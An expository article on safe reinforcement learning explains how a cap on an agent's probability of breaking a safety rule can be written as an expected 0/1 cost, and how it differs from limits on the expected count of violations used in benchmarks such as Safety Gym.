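# Violation probability as an expected 0/1 cost, and why a cap on it is not a reward

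## The problem: high reward with a limited chance of breaking a rule

A violation probability is the chance that an agent, acting in a given way, breaks a stated safety rule at least once before its task ends. The idea belongs to the theory of sequential decisions, which covers robots, industrial controllers and other systems that act repeatedly in surroundings no one can fully predict. Engineers usually give such a system one number to maximise, the reward. If they also want the system to respect a rule, they can add a cap, for example by requiring it to earn as much reward as possible while breaking the rule in no more than 5% of runs.

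The violation probability equals the average of a quantity that is 1 in a run with a violation and 0 otherwise. Reward also enters the problem as an average, but a single reward can replace the cap on violation probability only in some cases.

### Markov decision processes

The standard model of such problems is the Markov decision process (MDP). Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward, introduces it in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. At each time step, the agent observes the state, a description of the current situation, and chooses an action. The agent then receives a reward, which is a single number, and the environment moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action.

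"Markov" means that once one knows the current state, earlier history adds nothing to the prediction of what comes next. Sutton and Barto treat this as a requirement on the description rather than on the world, so the state has to include any past event that still affects the future. It may therefore need to record whether the agent has already broken a rule.

An episode is one complete run of the task, from a starting state to an end, after which everything resets. A game of chess is an episode, and so is a trip through a maze. The trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one episode. Some tasks, such as keeping a chemical process running, have no natural end, but a rule about what may happen "at least once" must apply to a definite period, and the episode is that period.

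A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. In the most general form, which Feinberg and Shwartz set out in the introduction to their *Handbook of Markov Decision Processes*, a policy takes the whole history so far and returns a probability for each available action. A deterministic policy is the special case in which the same situation always leads to the same action. Authors differ on whether "policy" alone means the general form or the deterministic one. The general form is the useful one for caps, so a policy here may involve chance unless stated otherwise.

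Because the environment is uncertain, and the policy may be too, one policy can produce many different trajectories. It does fix how probable each of them is. Add up the rewards along a trajectory and the result is the return of that episode. Average the return over all trajectories, each weighted by its probability, and the result is the expected return of the policy π:

J(π) = E[r₀ + r₁ + r₂ + …]

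Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ is the reward at the next, and the sum runs to the end of the episode. Many treatments instead use the discounted sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps after the first counts as 8.1. Discounting lets a designer choose how much future rewards count, and it keeps the sum finite in tasks that never end. Short episodes often don't need discounting, and setting γ = 1 gives the plain sum.

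### Two demands on a policy

The simplest objective for an agent is to find the policy with the largest J(π), with bad events counted as negative rewards. Sutton and Barto give the example of an office robot that collects empty drink cans. It earns 1 for each can and loses 3 whenever its battery runs flat and someone has to rescue it. One rescue therefore cancels the reward from three cans, but these rewards don't set a limit on how often the robot may need rescuing. That frequency is whatever results from the policy that maximizes J(π).

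Some bad events are awkward to handle with a penalty in the reward. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (Geibel and Wysotzki, 2011; first appeared in 2005) gives the example of a chemical plant that may explode if temperature or pressure climbs too high. The return is the plant's yield, and it seemed wrong to Geibel and Wysotzki to let the same number also reflect the harm from an explosion that could kill people. They also objected on practical grounds that a large penalty for explosions will make the best policy steer away from them, but the designer still does not know how large the remaining risk is. The designer often wants to set a threshold for that risk and have the agent stay under it.

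That is the second demand. Write P(π) for the violation probability of a policy, the chance that an episode under π contains at least one violation, and δ for the cap. The problem is then:

maximise J(π) subject to P(π) ≤ δ

A policy with P(π) ≤ δ is feasible, and the feasible policy with the highest reward is the capped optimum. If even the most careful policy carries a risk above δ, no policy is feasible. Geibel and Wysotzki state that they want the most reward available while the risk stays under the threshold, not the smallest possible risk, so the agent is free to take as much risk as δ allows.

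The 5% cap applies to a policy's probability of breaking the rule. A single episode either contains a violation or does not, and neither outcome shows whether the policy exceeds the cap. Checking that requires knowing the probabilities or estimating them from many episodes.

A small experiment by Geibel and Wysotzki shows that maximising reward can conflict with limiting risk. The agent moves on a six-by-six grid where the eleven squares along two edges are dangerous and end the episode. It earns 1 for reaching either of two goal squares, and later rewards count for less (γ = 0.9), so it benefits from arriving sooner. One goal is right beside the dangerous edges and the other is far from them. Each move has a 0.21 probability of going in a direction the agent did not choose. Geibel and Wysotzki capped the risk at 0.13 for each possible starting square separately. The policy that maximised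 reward alone had an average value of about 0.46, but its risk was above the cap from two of the starting squares. The policy that minimised risk stayed under the cap from all 25 and had a value of about 0.442. The loss of value is small here, and they could measure it only because they computed value and risk separately.

### Constrained Markov decision processes

The second demand is one case of a more general problem, the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) defines a CMDP as an MDP with added cost functions C₁, …, Cₘ and bounds d₁, …, dₘ. Each cost function assigns a number to every step, just as the reward does. The task is to maximise the expected total reward while keeping the expected total of each cost within its bound.

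Some authors set minimums on rewards instead of caps on costs. The computer scientist Csaba Szepesvári, in his 2020 essay *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, has one main reward and several secondary ones that must each reach a minimum. A change of sign turns one version into the other. His examples include a government that wants to slow an epidemic without stopping the economy, a self-driving car that has to balance safety, efficiency and comfort, and a robot that must maintain a certain success rate while keeping its running costs low. He also notes that every ordinary MDP is a CMDP with an empty list of constraints. The more interesting question is whether a problem with constraints can always be rewritten as one without them.

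A CMDP limits expected costs, while a violation cap limits a probability, and researchers distinguish the two kinds of constraint. The summary of *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 conference paper, describes a vehicle under several constraints. An expectation constraint limits its average carbon dioxide emissions. Wear and tear falls under a chance constraint, which limits the probability of a bad outcome. Fuel falls under an anytime constraint, which must hold throughout the trip, or the vehicle may never arrive. A violation cap is a chance constraint by this classification, but it can also be written as an expectation constraint, because the probability of a violation is the expected value of a 0/1 cost. The problem is then a CMDP with a single cost and the bound δ.

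### Where the two ideas come from

Chance constraints are older than reinforcement learning. Charnes and Cooper (1959), in *Chance-Constrained Programming*, presented them as a tool for planning over time under uncertainty and worked through an industrial example. Their method first finds the best probability distributions, then looks for decision rules of a prescribed form that come as close to those distributions as possible. Charnes and Cooper (1963), in *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints*, described the approach as allowing violations "up to specified probability limits", and looked for conditions under which a planner could replace the uncertain problem with one with no random elements. Accepting a stated probability of failure is a compromise, since insisting that a limit always hold may cost far too much or be impossible.

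Markov decision processes took shape over the same years. Feinberg and Shwartz trace them to work in the 1940s and 1950s on inventories, statistical testing and games, and to Richard Bellman's dynamic programming, which solves a long problem by working backwards from its end. They say most research dealt with a single objective until about the early 1980s. Research then turned increasingly to several criteria at once. Classical dynamic programming needs a suitable single objective, so it usually cannot directly solve problems with constraints on other criteria. Linear and convex programming are often more natural tools for those problems. Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* became the standard reference for the constrained case.

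This history gives one practical reason to hope that a cap will reduce to a reward, because a designer could then adjust the reward and solve the problem with any ordinary single-objective method.

### The reward hypothesis

There is also a reason of principle, the reward hypothesis proposed by Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. It holds that any goal an agent could have can be well understood as "maximization of the expected value of the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal". The scalar signal, a single number, is the reward of the MDP. Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, credit the hypothesis to Sutton in 2004 and Michael Littman in 2017.

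*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) combines the reward hypothesis with John McCarthy's description of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. If both are right, succeeding at reinforcement learning is enough to succeed at building artificial intelligence. "Earn what you can, but keep the chance of an accident under 5%" seems like an ordinary goal. If no reward expresses it, either the hypothesis needs a qualification or something is wrong with the goal.

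How damaging that would be depends on how one reads the hypothesis. Szepesvári takes it as advice that research will move fastest if it concentrates on problems with one objective. Constrained problems do little to weaken that advice. On a narrower reading, a single reward function is enough for whatever problem we want an agent to solve, and CMDPs conflict directly with this claim. Bowling and colleagues list CMDPs among the standing challenges to the hypothesis, alongside human irrationality and attitudes to risk.

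The reward hypothesis is still disputed. It is one of the three "dogmas" in the title of *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024). A reply, *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025), uses an animal's version of the capped problem as a counterexample: "gather food while keeping risk within a survival budget". In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) identify a condition under which preferences require a reward with two components instead of one, and compare the resulting problems with CMDPs.

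### A robot with two routes

Suppose a delivery robot carries one parcel per episode, and the safety rule is that it must not bump into anyone. At the start, it chooses between two routes. The slow route earns a reward of 6 and has no risk of a collision, so its violation probability is 0. The fast route earns 10 but runs through a crowded corridor, and one episode in ten on that route includes a collision, so its violation probability is 0.10. The robot receives the 10 whether or not it hits someone, so the reward does not reflect the rule. The cap on violation probability is δ = 0.05.

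This MDP has one starting state with two actions, and the robot makes no further choices after that. A policy is therefore one number, the probability of taking the fast route. Always taking the fast route gives the highest expected reward, but it exceeds the cap. The best policy under the cap is less obvious, because a policy may choose between the routes at random.

Both quantities in the problem are averages over the same trajectories. The expected reward is the average of the robot's total reward, and the violation probability is the average of a number that is 1 if the robot hits someone and 0 otherwise. A designer can subtract a multiple of this number from the total reward in every episode, and the result is still a single reward with an expected value. Why, then, is a cap on the violation probability not just another reward?

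## Writing the probability as an expected 0/1 cost

Let A be an event, such as "the robot hits someone during the episode", and let 1{A} be the 0/1 cost that equals 1 if A happens and 0 if it does not. An expected value weights each possible value by its probability, so:

E[1{A}] = 1 · P(A) + 0 · (1 − P(A))

E[1{A}] = P(A)

On the delivery robot's fast route, both sides equal 0.10. The argument works for any event and is not specific to MDPs.

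Each cost in a CMDP depends only on the situation at one step, but the 0/1 cost depends on the whole trajectory. To use it in a CMDP, one therefore has to split it into per-step costs that add up to 1 in every episode with a violation and to 0 in every other episode.

### Why the current state is not enough

Suppose an episode has two steps, and at each step the robot is either clear of people (C) or bumping into someone (B). Let c₁ be the cost at the first step and c₂ the cost at the second. The totals should satisfy four equations:

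c₁(C) + c₂(C) = 0

c₁(C) + c₂(B) = 1

c₁(B) + c₂(C) = 1

c₁(B) + c₂(B) = 1

Adding the two middle equations and subtracting the top one gives c₁(B) + c₂(B) = 2, which contradicts the bottom one. So no choice of costs works, even if c₁ and c₂ are different functions. The cost of a bump at the second step should be 1 if it is the robot's first bump and 0 otherwise, but the current state doesn't include whether the robot has bumped before. (A cost of 1 for every bump adds up to the number of bumps, whose average is only an upper bound on the violation probability, as *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes.) A cost that also depended on the previous state would work in this example, but it would fail if a step without a bump separated the two bumps.

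Control theorists meet the same obstacle. Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2023), in *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies*, write "every state was safe" as a product of 0/1 factors, one for each time step. Dynamic programming can't handle this product directly, because the product depends on the full trajectory and each dynamic programming step uses only the current state.

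### Ending the episode at the first violation

One solution is to make a second violation impossible. *Reinforcement Learning with Bounded Risk* (Geibel, 2001) defines risk as the probability of entering a "fatal" state. Geibel and Wysotzki later showed how to write this risk as a sum of costs.

They divide the states that end an episode into error states and harmless ones, such as goals. Then they add one artificial state, η. From any ending state the agent moves to η, and it stays there forever. The move from an error state to η costs 1, and every other move costs 0. Write ρ(x) for the violation probability of an episode that starts in state x and follows the policy π. Their Proposition 4.1 is that

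ρ(x) = E[c₀ + c₁ + c₂ + …]

where c₀, c₁ and so on are the costs along a trajectory from x. For the proof, consider an episode that reaches an error state. The agent then moves from that state to η, and because it never leaves η, it makes such a move exactly once. The costs add up to 1. In an episode that never reaches an error state, every cost is 0. The sum is therefore the 0/1 cost of a violation, and its expected value is the probability of a violation.

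The agent incurs the cost when it leaves the error state, not when it enters. This matters only if an episode begins in an error state. The agent then leaves an error state without ever entering one, so the total cost is still 1, as it should be.

The cost's discount factor matters much more, and it must be exactly 1. With a smaller γ, a late violation would add less than 1 to the sum, so the sum would no longer be either 0 or 1. The reward can still be discounted, as in Geibel's 2001 paper, which combined a discounted reward with an undiscounted risk.

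### A recursion for the violation probability

Now that the violation probability is an expected sum of per-step costs, it obeys the same kind of equation as any expected return. For a policy that looks only at the current state:

ρ(x) = 1 if x is an error state

ρ(x) = 0 if x is a harmless ending state

ρ(x) = Σ p(x′ | x) ρ(x′) for every other x

Here p(x′ | x) is the probability of moving from x to x′ under the policy, and the sum runs over all next states x′. The last line comes from splitting the episodes by their first move. After a move to x′, the chance of a violation is ρ(x′), whatever came before.

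The robot's fast route can serve as an example, if a collision ends the episode for now. The chain has three states: corridor, collision and delivered. At each time step in the corridor, the robot hits someone with probability 0.02, delivers the parcel with probability 0.18, and is still in the corridor with probability 0.80. The recursion gives

ρ(corridor) = 0.02 · 1 + 0.18 · 0 + 0.80 · ρ(corridor)

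so 0.20 · ρ(corridor) = 0.02, and ρ(corridor) = 0.10. A direct count agrees. The robot has its collision at the first step with probability 0.02, at the second with probability 0.80 · 0.02 = 0.016, at the third with probability 0.0128, and so on, and these numbers add up to 0.02 / (1 − 0.80) = 0.10.

With more states there are more equations. In the lecture notes *Markov Chains*, Cameron (2022) gives the example of a particle that wanders at random along the edges of a cube and disappears at either of two opposite corners. We call one of these corners the bad one. Symmetry leaves two unknowns, the probability a of ending at the bad corner from a corner next to it and the probability b of ending there from a corner two edges away. The equations are a = 1/3 + (2/3)b and b = (2/3)a, so a = 3/5 and b = 2/5.

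With a discount of 1, the recursion can have more than one solution. If the robot's policy is to wait in the corridor forever and nothing ever happens to it there, the recursion reduces to ρ(corridor) = ρ(corridor), which is true for every number, although the violation probability is 0. Cameron proves that the correct probabilities are always the smallest non-negative solution. In a finite chain that is certain to reach an ending state, there is only one solution.

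### When the episode continues after a violation

Many violations do not end the task. The delivery robot, for example, can bump into someone and still deliver its parcel. A designer could model the episode as ending at the bump. This would give the correct violation probability but leave out any reward the robot earned afterwards.

In some tasks this does no harm. Geibel and Wysotzki use the device for a tank that feeds a distillation column. The tank's level must stay between 0.25 and 0.75 over 16 time steps. The reward is minus the squared difference between the outflow and its ideal value, so the highest possible reward is 0. They end the process at the first violation and count all later reward as 0, because further violations do not affect the cap and the controller could therefore run the ideal outflow from then on, earning 0 anyway.

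For the delivery robot the same device would remove a reward of 10, and a better solution is to add a violation flag to the state. The flag f is 0 until the first violation and 1 from then on:

fₜ₊₁ = 1 if fₜ = 1 or the state at step t + 1 is unsafe, and 0 otherwise

The state is now the pair (s, f), and the cost of a step is the change in the flag, fₜ₊₁ − fₜ. This is 1 at the step where the first violation happens and 0 at all other steps. If the episode starts safely and lasts T steps, the costs add up to

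(f₁ − f₀) + (f₂ − f₁) + … + (f_T − f_T₋₁) = f_T − f₀ = f_T

The final flag is the 0/1 cost, so its expected value is the violation probability. In the two-step example, the flag separates a first bump from a repeated one, so the first can have a cost of 1 and the repeat a cost of 0.

Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2024), in *Joint Chance Constrained Optimal Control via Linear Programming*, use the opposite flag, which starts at 1 and drops to 0 at the first unsafe state. They prove by induction that its final value is 1 exactly when every state was safe. They also handle rules of the form "reach the target without touching an obstacle on the way". The flag then needs three values to record whether the agent has succeeded, has failed or is still on its way.

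A two-valued flag at most doubles the number of states. In *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026) assume that the system can never leave the error state. They remark that this loses no generality because, if the system can leave that state, a binary variable can record that the system has entered it.

### When a violation means too much in total

Some rules limit a total, such as the amount of a pollutant a plant releases in a day. For these rules, the state has to include the running total rather than just a flag, because whether the next release breaks the limit depends on how much the plant has already released. At the end of the episode, the agent incurs a cost of 1 if the total is above the limit and 0 if it is not.

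The running total also affects which actions are best. Xu and Mannor, in *Probabilistic Goal Markov Decision Processes*, show this with a two-step problem in which the agent aims for a total reward of at least 0. The first step gives +1 or −1 with equal probability, whatever the agent does. At the second step, the agent can choose a safe action that gives 0, or a gamble that gives +1 or −2 with equal probability. An agent that always plays safe succeeds only if the first step gave +1, which has probability 0.5. An agent that always gambles also succeeds with probability 0.5, since two of the four equally likely totals (+2, −1, 0 and −3) are at least 0. An agent that knows its running total can play safe after +1 and gamble after −1, which succeeds with probability 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. The state at the second step is the same in both cases, so a policy that depends only on that state cannot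 do this.

A designer can instead track how much of the limit is left. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, compute a table of violation probabilities q(s, b, h) for each state s, remaining budget b and time h. At the final time, q is 1 if the budget is below 0 and 0 otherwise. They then work backwards, computing each earlier entry as the average of the entries that may follow it, with the current step's cost subtracted from the budget. To keep the table finite, they round the starting budget down and each cost up, so the violation probabilities in the table can be too high but never too low.

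Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, apply the same idea to text. The state is the prompt and the response so far, and each action adds one token (a word or part of a word). They add the remaining safety budget z to this state and update it by zₜ₊₁ = (zₜ − cₜ)/γ, where cₜ is the safety cost of the latest token. They divide by γ because they discount costs, so a given budget covers more cost later in the response. The text so far already determines all the earlier costs, but z condenses them into one number that a small network can use to evaluate a partial response. Ji and colleagues want the budget to hold with probability 1, which is stricter than a 5% cap.

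Running totals can require a lot of computation. If a task has 100 steps and the reward at each step is a whole number from −10 to 10, the total can take 2,001 values, so each original state becomes up to 2,001 states. Xu and Mannor prove that the general problem is NP-hard, so a fast method for every case would also give fast methods for a large family of problems for which nobody has found one.

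Their proof uses the knapsack problem, which is to collect enough value without exceeding a weight limit. The agent considers the items one at a time. Taking an item of weight w earns its value, but the agent then avoids ruin only with probability 1/2ʷ. After taking items of total weight W, it has avoided ruin with probability 1/2ᵂ, so a minimum on the probability of avoiding ruin works exactly like a weight limit. The difficulty comes from large numbers. When the rewards are whole numbers of moderate size, the running-total method solves the problem in reasonable time.

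### Objectives, mixtures and caps

If the goal is to make the violation probability as small as possible, the problem is now an ordinary MDP. The reward is −1 for the first violation and 0 for everything else, and the designer can use any standard method. The recursion needs only one change, which is to choose the action with the lowest value in each state:

ρ*(x) = min over actions u of Σ p(x′ | x, u) ρ*(x′)

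The probability of success can be written the same way, with a reward in place of the cost. *Parameter-Independent Strategies for pMDPs via POMDPs* (2018) states as a standard result that the probability of reaching a target equals the expected undiscounted total of a suitable reward. Xu and Mannor give the example of a driver catching a plane, who cares less about the average journey time than about the chance of arriving before departure. That chance can be expressed with a single reward. The goal of making accidents as unlikely as possible is therefore consistent with the reward hypothesis.

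The violation probability is also easy to calculate for a mixture, a policy that picks between other policies by chance at the start of the episode. If it picks π₁ with probability p and π₂ otherwise, then

P(mixture) = p · P(π₁) + (1 − p) · P(π₂)

This follows from splitting the episodes by the policy the agent picked. Expected reward averages the same way. If the delivery robot takes the fast route in 30% of episodes, its violation probability is 0.3 · 0.10 = 0.03 and its expected reward is 0.3 · 10 + 0.7 · 6 = 7.2.

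The formula requires the agent to choose one policy at the start and follow it throughout. Suppose a violation happens only when the agent takes action a and then action b. A policy that always takes a never causes a violation, and neither does one that always takes b, so every mixture of the two has a violation probability of 0. But an agent that tosses a fair coin to choose between a and b at each of two steps takes a and then b with probability 0.25.

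Xu and Mannor show that randomising between policies does not help an agent that only maximises a probability of success. The mixture's success probability is an average of the policies' success probabilities, so at least one policy does as well as the mixture. This argument fails when the agent maximises reward under a cap on the violation probability, because the policy with the higher reward may be the one that breaks the cap.

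The capped problem becomes a CMDP once the designer adds the flag or the running total to the state. Xu and Mannor add the running total and get a standard CMDP that linear programming can solve, although its best policy may have to be randomized. Lu and Yi describe probability constraints as harder than ordinary CMDP constraints because they depend on the full trajectory and break the linear structure that makes CMDPs tractable, but this applies to the original state, without those additions.

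Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, warn that the 0/1 cost is a poor signal to learn from. A policy that respects a 5% cap has a cost of 0 in at least 19 out of 20 episodes on average, so the agent sees few examples of what it should avoid.

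## Counting violations instead of asking whether one occurred

Many researchers avoid this sparse signal by assigning a cost of 1 to every unsafe step instead of only the first. The agent then learns more from a bad episode, and the state needs no violation flag because each cost depends only on the current situation. Belzner and Wirsing point out in *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints with Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that an episode's total cost measures how often violations happened, which is a finer learning signal than whether one happened. But the expected total cost is not the violation probability.

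Write cₜ for the cost at step t, which is 1 if that step is unsafe and 0 otherwise, and N = c₀ + c₁ + c₂ + … for the number of unsafe steps in the episode. The expected value of each cₜ is the probability that step t is unsafe, and expected values add:

E[N] = P(step 0 is unsafe) + P(step 1 is unsafe) + …

This is the expected violation count. It can be greater than 1, which no probability can be. The violation probability is P(N ≥ 1), and since episodes without a violation add nothing to the count,

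E[N] = P(N ≥ 1) · E[N | N ≥ 1]

The last factor is the average number of unsafe steps in an episode that has at least one. If violations never last more than one step and never recur, this factor is 1 and the expected count equals the probability. Otherwise the expected count is larger.

### How far the count and the probability can differ

Suppose the delivery robot's episodes last 100 steps, and a collision on the fast route leaves the robot pressed against someone for 20 of them. The violation probability of the fast route is still 0.10, but its expected violation count is 0.10 · 20 = 2. If a designer wants to cap the violation probability at 5% but mistakenly applies the 0.05 limit to the expected count, the robot can take the fast route in only 2.5% of episodes, since 0.025 · 2 = 0.05. The violation probability is then 0.025 · 0.10 = 0.0025, a twentieth of the intended cap. The expected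 reward is 6.1, only slightly more than the 6 from always taking the slow route.

A limit on the count can also be far too loose. If the limit is an expected 25 unsafe steps in an episode of 1,000, a policy with exactly 25 unsafe steps in every episode meets it, even though its violation probability is 1. A policy that is unsafe at every step in 2.5% of episodes and safe in the rest also meets it, with a violation probability of 0.025. An expected count of 25 is therefore compatible with any violation probability from 0.025 to 1.

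### The limit of 25 in Safety Gym

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, OpenAI, 2019) introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks with a limit on the expected number of unsafe steps. Robots have to reach goals, press buttons or push boxes while keeping away from dangerous areas, fragile vases and moving objects. By default, the cost is 1 at a step with an unsafe interaction and 0 at any other step. In the paper's experiments, episodes last 1,000 steps and the expected total cost may not exceed 25, so a robot may be unsafe in at most 2.5% of steps on average. Designers who use the benchmark can choose a different limit.

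The successor benchmark, *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), also compares algorithms under a cost limit of 25 and reports costs as multiples of it. *OmniSafe* (2023), a software library for the same field, uses 25 as the target cost for a safe policy too. Some of its algorithms end an episode once the cost exceeds the permitted range, and several of these have an average cost of exactly 25.00. If no episode can cost more than 25, an average of 25.00 means that every episode reached 25, so these agents broke the rule in every episode and still met the target.

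Ray and colleagues count unsafe steps because fewer of them mean that fewer unsafe things happened, and they argue that equal total costs typically correspond to equal amounts of risk. This is plausible where harm builds up with exposure, as it does for a machine that runs too hot, but less plausible for collisions. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, object that a limit on total cost can allow a violation in every episode, although a self-driving car should not hit even one pedestrian.

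Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, instead object that total cost treats rare, severe events like frequent, mild ones. They propose measuring the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps in each episode and averaging it over episodes. An episode with one run of 20 unsafe steps then scores 20, while an episode with 20 isolated unsafe steps scores 1. Both episodes have a violation count of 20 and a 0/1 cost of 1, so neither of those measures distinguishes them.

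More recent results show how much the count and the probability differ in trained agents. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, tested their own method and ten older ones, including one named CUP, on Safety-Gymnasium tasks. They reported the average cost next to the share of episodes with no violation. Dividing the average cost by the share of episodes with a violation gives the average cost of a bad episode:

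| Task | Method | Average cost per episode | Episodes with a violation | Average cost of a bad episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer Velocity | SB-TRPO | 0.87 | 2% | about 44 |
| Swimmer Velocity | CUP | 0.14 | 10% | about 1.4 |
| Hopper Velocity | CUP | 0.43 | 28% | about 1.5 |
| Point Goal | SB-TRPO | 18 | 32% | about 56 |

On the swimming task, CUP has the lower average cost but five times as many episodes with a violation. The costs varied a lot between training runs, so the exact ratio means little. On the hopping task, more than a quarter of episodes contained a violation, even though the average cost was 0.43, far below the usual limit of 25.

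Wagner and colleagues want to abandon positive limits. They argue that no amount of catastrophic failure is acceptable, and that choosing a limit like 25 mixes up the definition of the problem with a setting of the algorithm. When they raised the limit for the older methods from 0 to 15, those methods became much less safe on the easier tasks and earned little extra reward. On the harder tasks, the methods earned modestly more reward but were clearly less safe.

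Limiting the expected number of violations to 0 is equivalent to limiting the probability of a violation to 0, because a cost that is never negative can average 0 only if violations have probability 0. This equivalence doesn't help a designer who will accept a 5% chance of a violation. Even with a limit of 0, every method fell well short of perfect safety on the harder tasks.

### When a limit on the count guarantees the cap

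A small enough limit on the count does guarantee the cap. In an episode without a violation, the per-episode 0/1 cost and N are both 0. In an episode with a violation, the 0/1 cost is 1 and N is at least 1. So the 0/1 cost is never larger than N, and taking expected values gives

P(N ≥ 1) ≤ E[N]

This is a case of Markov's inequality, by which a nonnegative quantity reaches a level a with probability at most its expected value divided by a. Here a = 1, so if E[N] ≤ δ, the violation probability is also at most δ. But a policy may keep the violation probability within the cap and still have a large expected count, as the fast route would under a cap of 0.10. If the limit on E[N] is 25, the inequality only shows that the probability is at most 25, which is true of every policy.

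The union bound, also known as Boole's inequality, leads to the same place from single steps. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities:

P(some step is unsafe) ≤ P(step 0 is unsafe) + P(step 1 is unsafe) + …

The right-hand side is E[N] again. What the union bound adds is a way to split the cap, by giving each step a share of δ. For an episode of 1,000 steps and δ = 0.05, an equal split gives each step

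0.05 / 1,000 = 0.00005

or one chance in 20,000.

How much this wastes depends on whether violations cluster. If every step uses its full allowance and the steps are independent, the violation probability is 1 − (1 − 0.00005)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0488, so the agent uses nearly all of its 5%. If violations come in runs of 20 steps, with at most one run per episode, the same allowance limits the probability to 0.0025. Real violations often come in runs, because a robot that has driven into a dangerous area needs time to get out.

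The equal split is also too cautious when the risk is concentrated in a few steps. Suppose the robot is at risk only during the 50 steps it spends in a crowded corridor. With 0.00005 for each of these steps, it can use at most 0.0025 of its cap, and the allowance for the other 950 steps goes unused. Giving each corridor step 0.001 would use the full 0.05 and still satisfy the union bound. Cordiano, He and De Schutter (2026), in *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints*, write that control engineers have historically handled such caps with Boole's inequality, and mention methods that redistribute the risk between steps to make the result less cautious.

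Their own solution replaces the inequality with a violation flag. This also works for a process that never ends, where an equal split would leave each step with an allowance of zero. A cap below 1 can be feasible there only if the probability of a first violation at step t shrinks quickly enough as t grows.

### How much reward the stricter limit costs

A designer may still prefer to limit the count, because standard algorithms can handle it. Chen and colleagues work out how much reward this gives up. Their episodes have T + 1 steps, numbered from 0 to T, and their step-level limit applies to the average share of steps that are safe:

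E[share of safe steps] ≥ 1 − δ/(T + 1)

The unsafe share is then at most δ/(T + 1), and multiplying it by the number of steps gives E[N] ≤ δ. Every policy that meets the limit therefore also satisfies the cap. For 1,000 steps and δ = 0.05, the agent must be safe in at least 99.995% of steps.

Let R_cap be the highest expected reward under the cap on violation probability, and R_step the highest under the step-level limit. Their Theorem 1 is that

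R_step ≤ R_cap ≤ R_step + κ · δT/(T + 1)

where κ is the rate at which the best reward rises as the designer allows a larger unsafe share. (Chen and colleagues write it as a Lagrange multiplier, λ̂*.)

The left inequality holds because every policy that meets the step-level limit also respects the cap, so the best reward under the cap is at least as high. The right inequality uses a looser limit that allows an average unsafe share of δ. Any policy that respects the cap meets this looser limit, because at most a share δ of its episodes contain unsafe steps, and the unsafe share within each of those episodes is at most 1. The best reward under the looser limit is therefore at least R_cap. Loosening the limit raises the allowed unsafe share from δ/(T + 1) to δ, an increase of δT/(T + 1). Because the agent can mix policies, each further increase in the allowance adds no more reward than an earlier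 increase of the same size, so the whole increase adds at most κ times its size. The proof assumes that the agent's policy can take any form, which a neural network satisfies only approximately.

The bound can be very loose. On the delivery robot's fast route, the average unsafe share is 2/100 = 0.02 and the extra reward is 4, so κ = 4/0.02 = 200. With δ = 0.05 and 100 steps, the reward given up is at most 200 · 0.05 · 0.99 = 9.9. The theorem therefore places the best reward under the cap between 6.1 and 16, although no policy can earn more than 10. The bound is more useful for small δ, provided that κ does not grow too much as the limit tightens. Chen and colleagues interpret κ as measuring how hard the limit is to meet, so the bound is tightest when the limit is easy to meet.

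Chen and colleagues also measured the difference in a navigation task. An agent moves around a 10-by-10 square with five obstacles and tries to reach a goal near one corner, with a horizon of T = 20. The reward at each step is minus the squared distance to the goal. They trained some policies with a bonus for each safe step and others with a bonus for completing the whole episode safely, varying the size of both bonuses. They then ran 500 evaluation episodes from random starting points and measured every policy's safety as the share of episodes without a violation. At equal safety, the policies trained with the whole-episode bonus had a higher average return overall. A likely reason is that the step bonus also rewards the agent for shortening its violations, which reduces the task reward without increasing the share of safe episodes.

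The same pattern appeared in a harder version with T = 100, one large obstacle in the middle of the square and a much simpler form of policy. Both tasks are small, and the evidence from larger ones is harder to interpret. In a Safety Gym task with a simulated car, an agent trained on the violation probability had a return of 14.62 and was safe in 99% of episodes, while an agent with a limit on total cost had a return of 7.85 and was safe in 89%. But the two agents also used different learning algorithms, so the type of limit may not explain the whole gap.

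In a lunar-landing task with a target of 95% safe episodes, the agent with a limit on total cost was safe in only 89%. By Markov's inequality, an expected count of at most 0.05 violations per episode would make at least 95% of episodes safe, so the agent must have exceeded that limit or trained under a looser one.

### Thresholds on the share of steps

Designers also use per-step costs because the thresholds are easy to understand. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, studied video game agents at Ubisoft. One agent had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying out of lava 99% of the time and having energy left 99% of the time.

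They first tried to get this behaviour with penalties in the reward, testing seven penalty weights for each requirement. With only the marker requirement, all seven training runs met it, and many also did well at the main task. When they added the lava requirement, 2 of 49 runs produced an agent that met both requirements and performed well. With all three requirements, none of 343 runs did.

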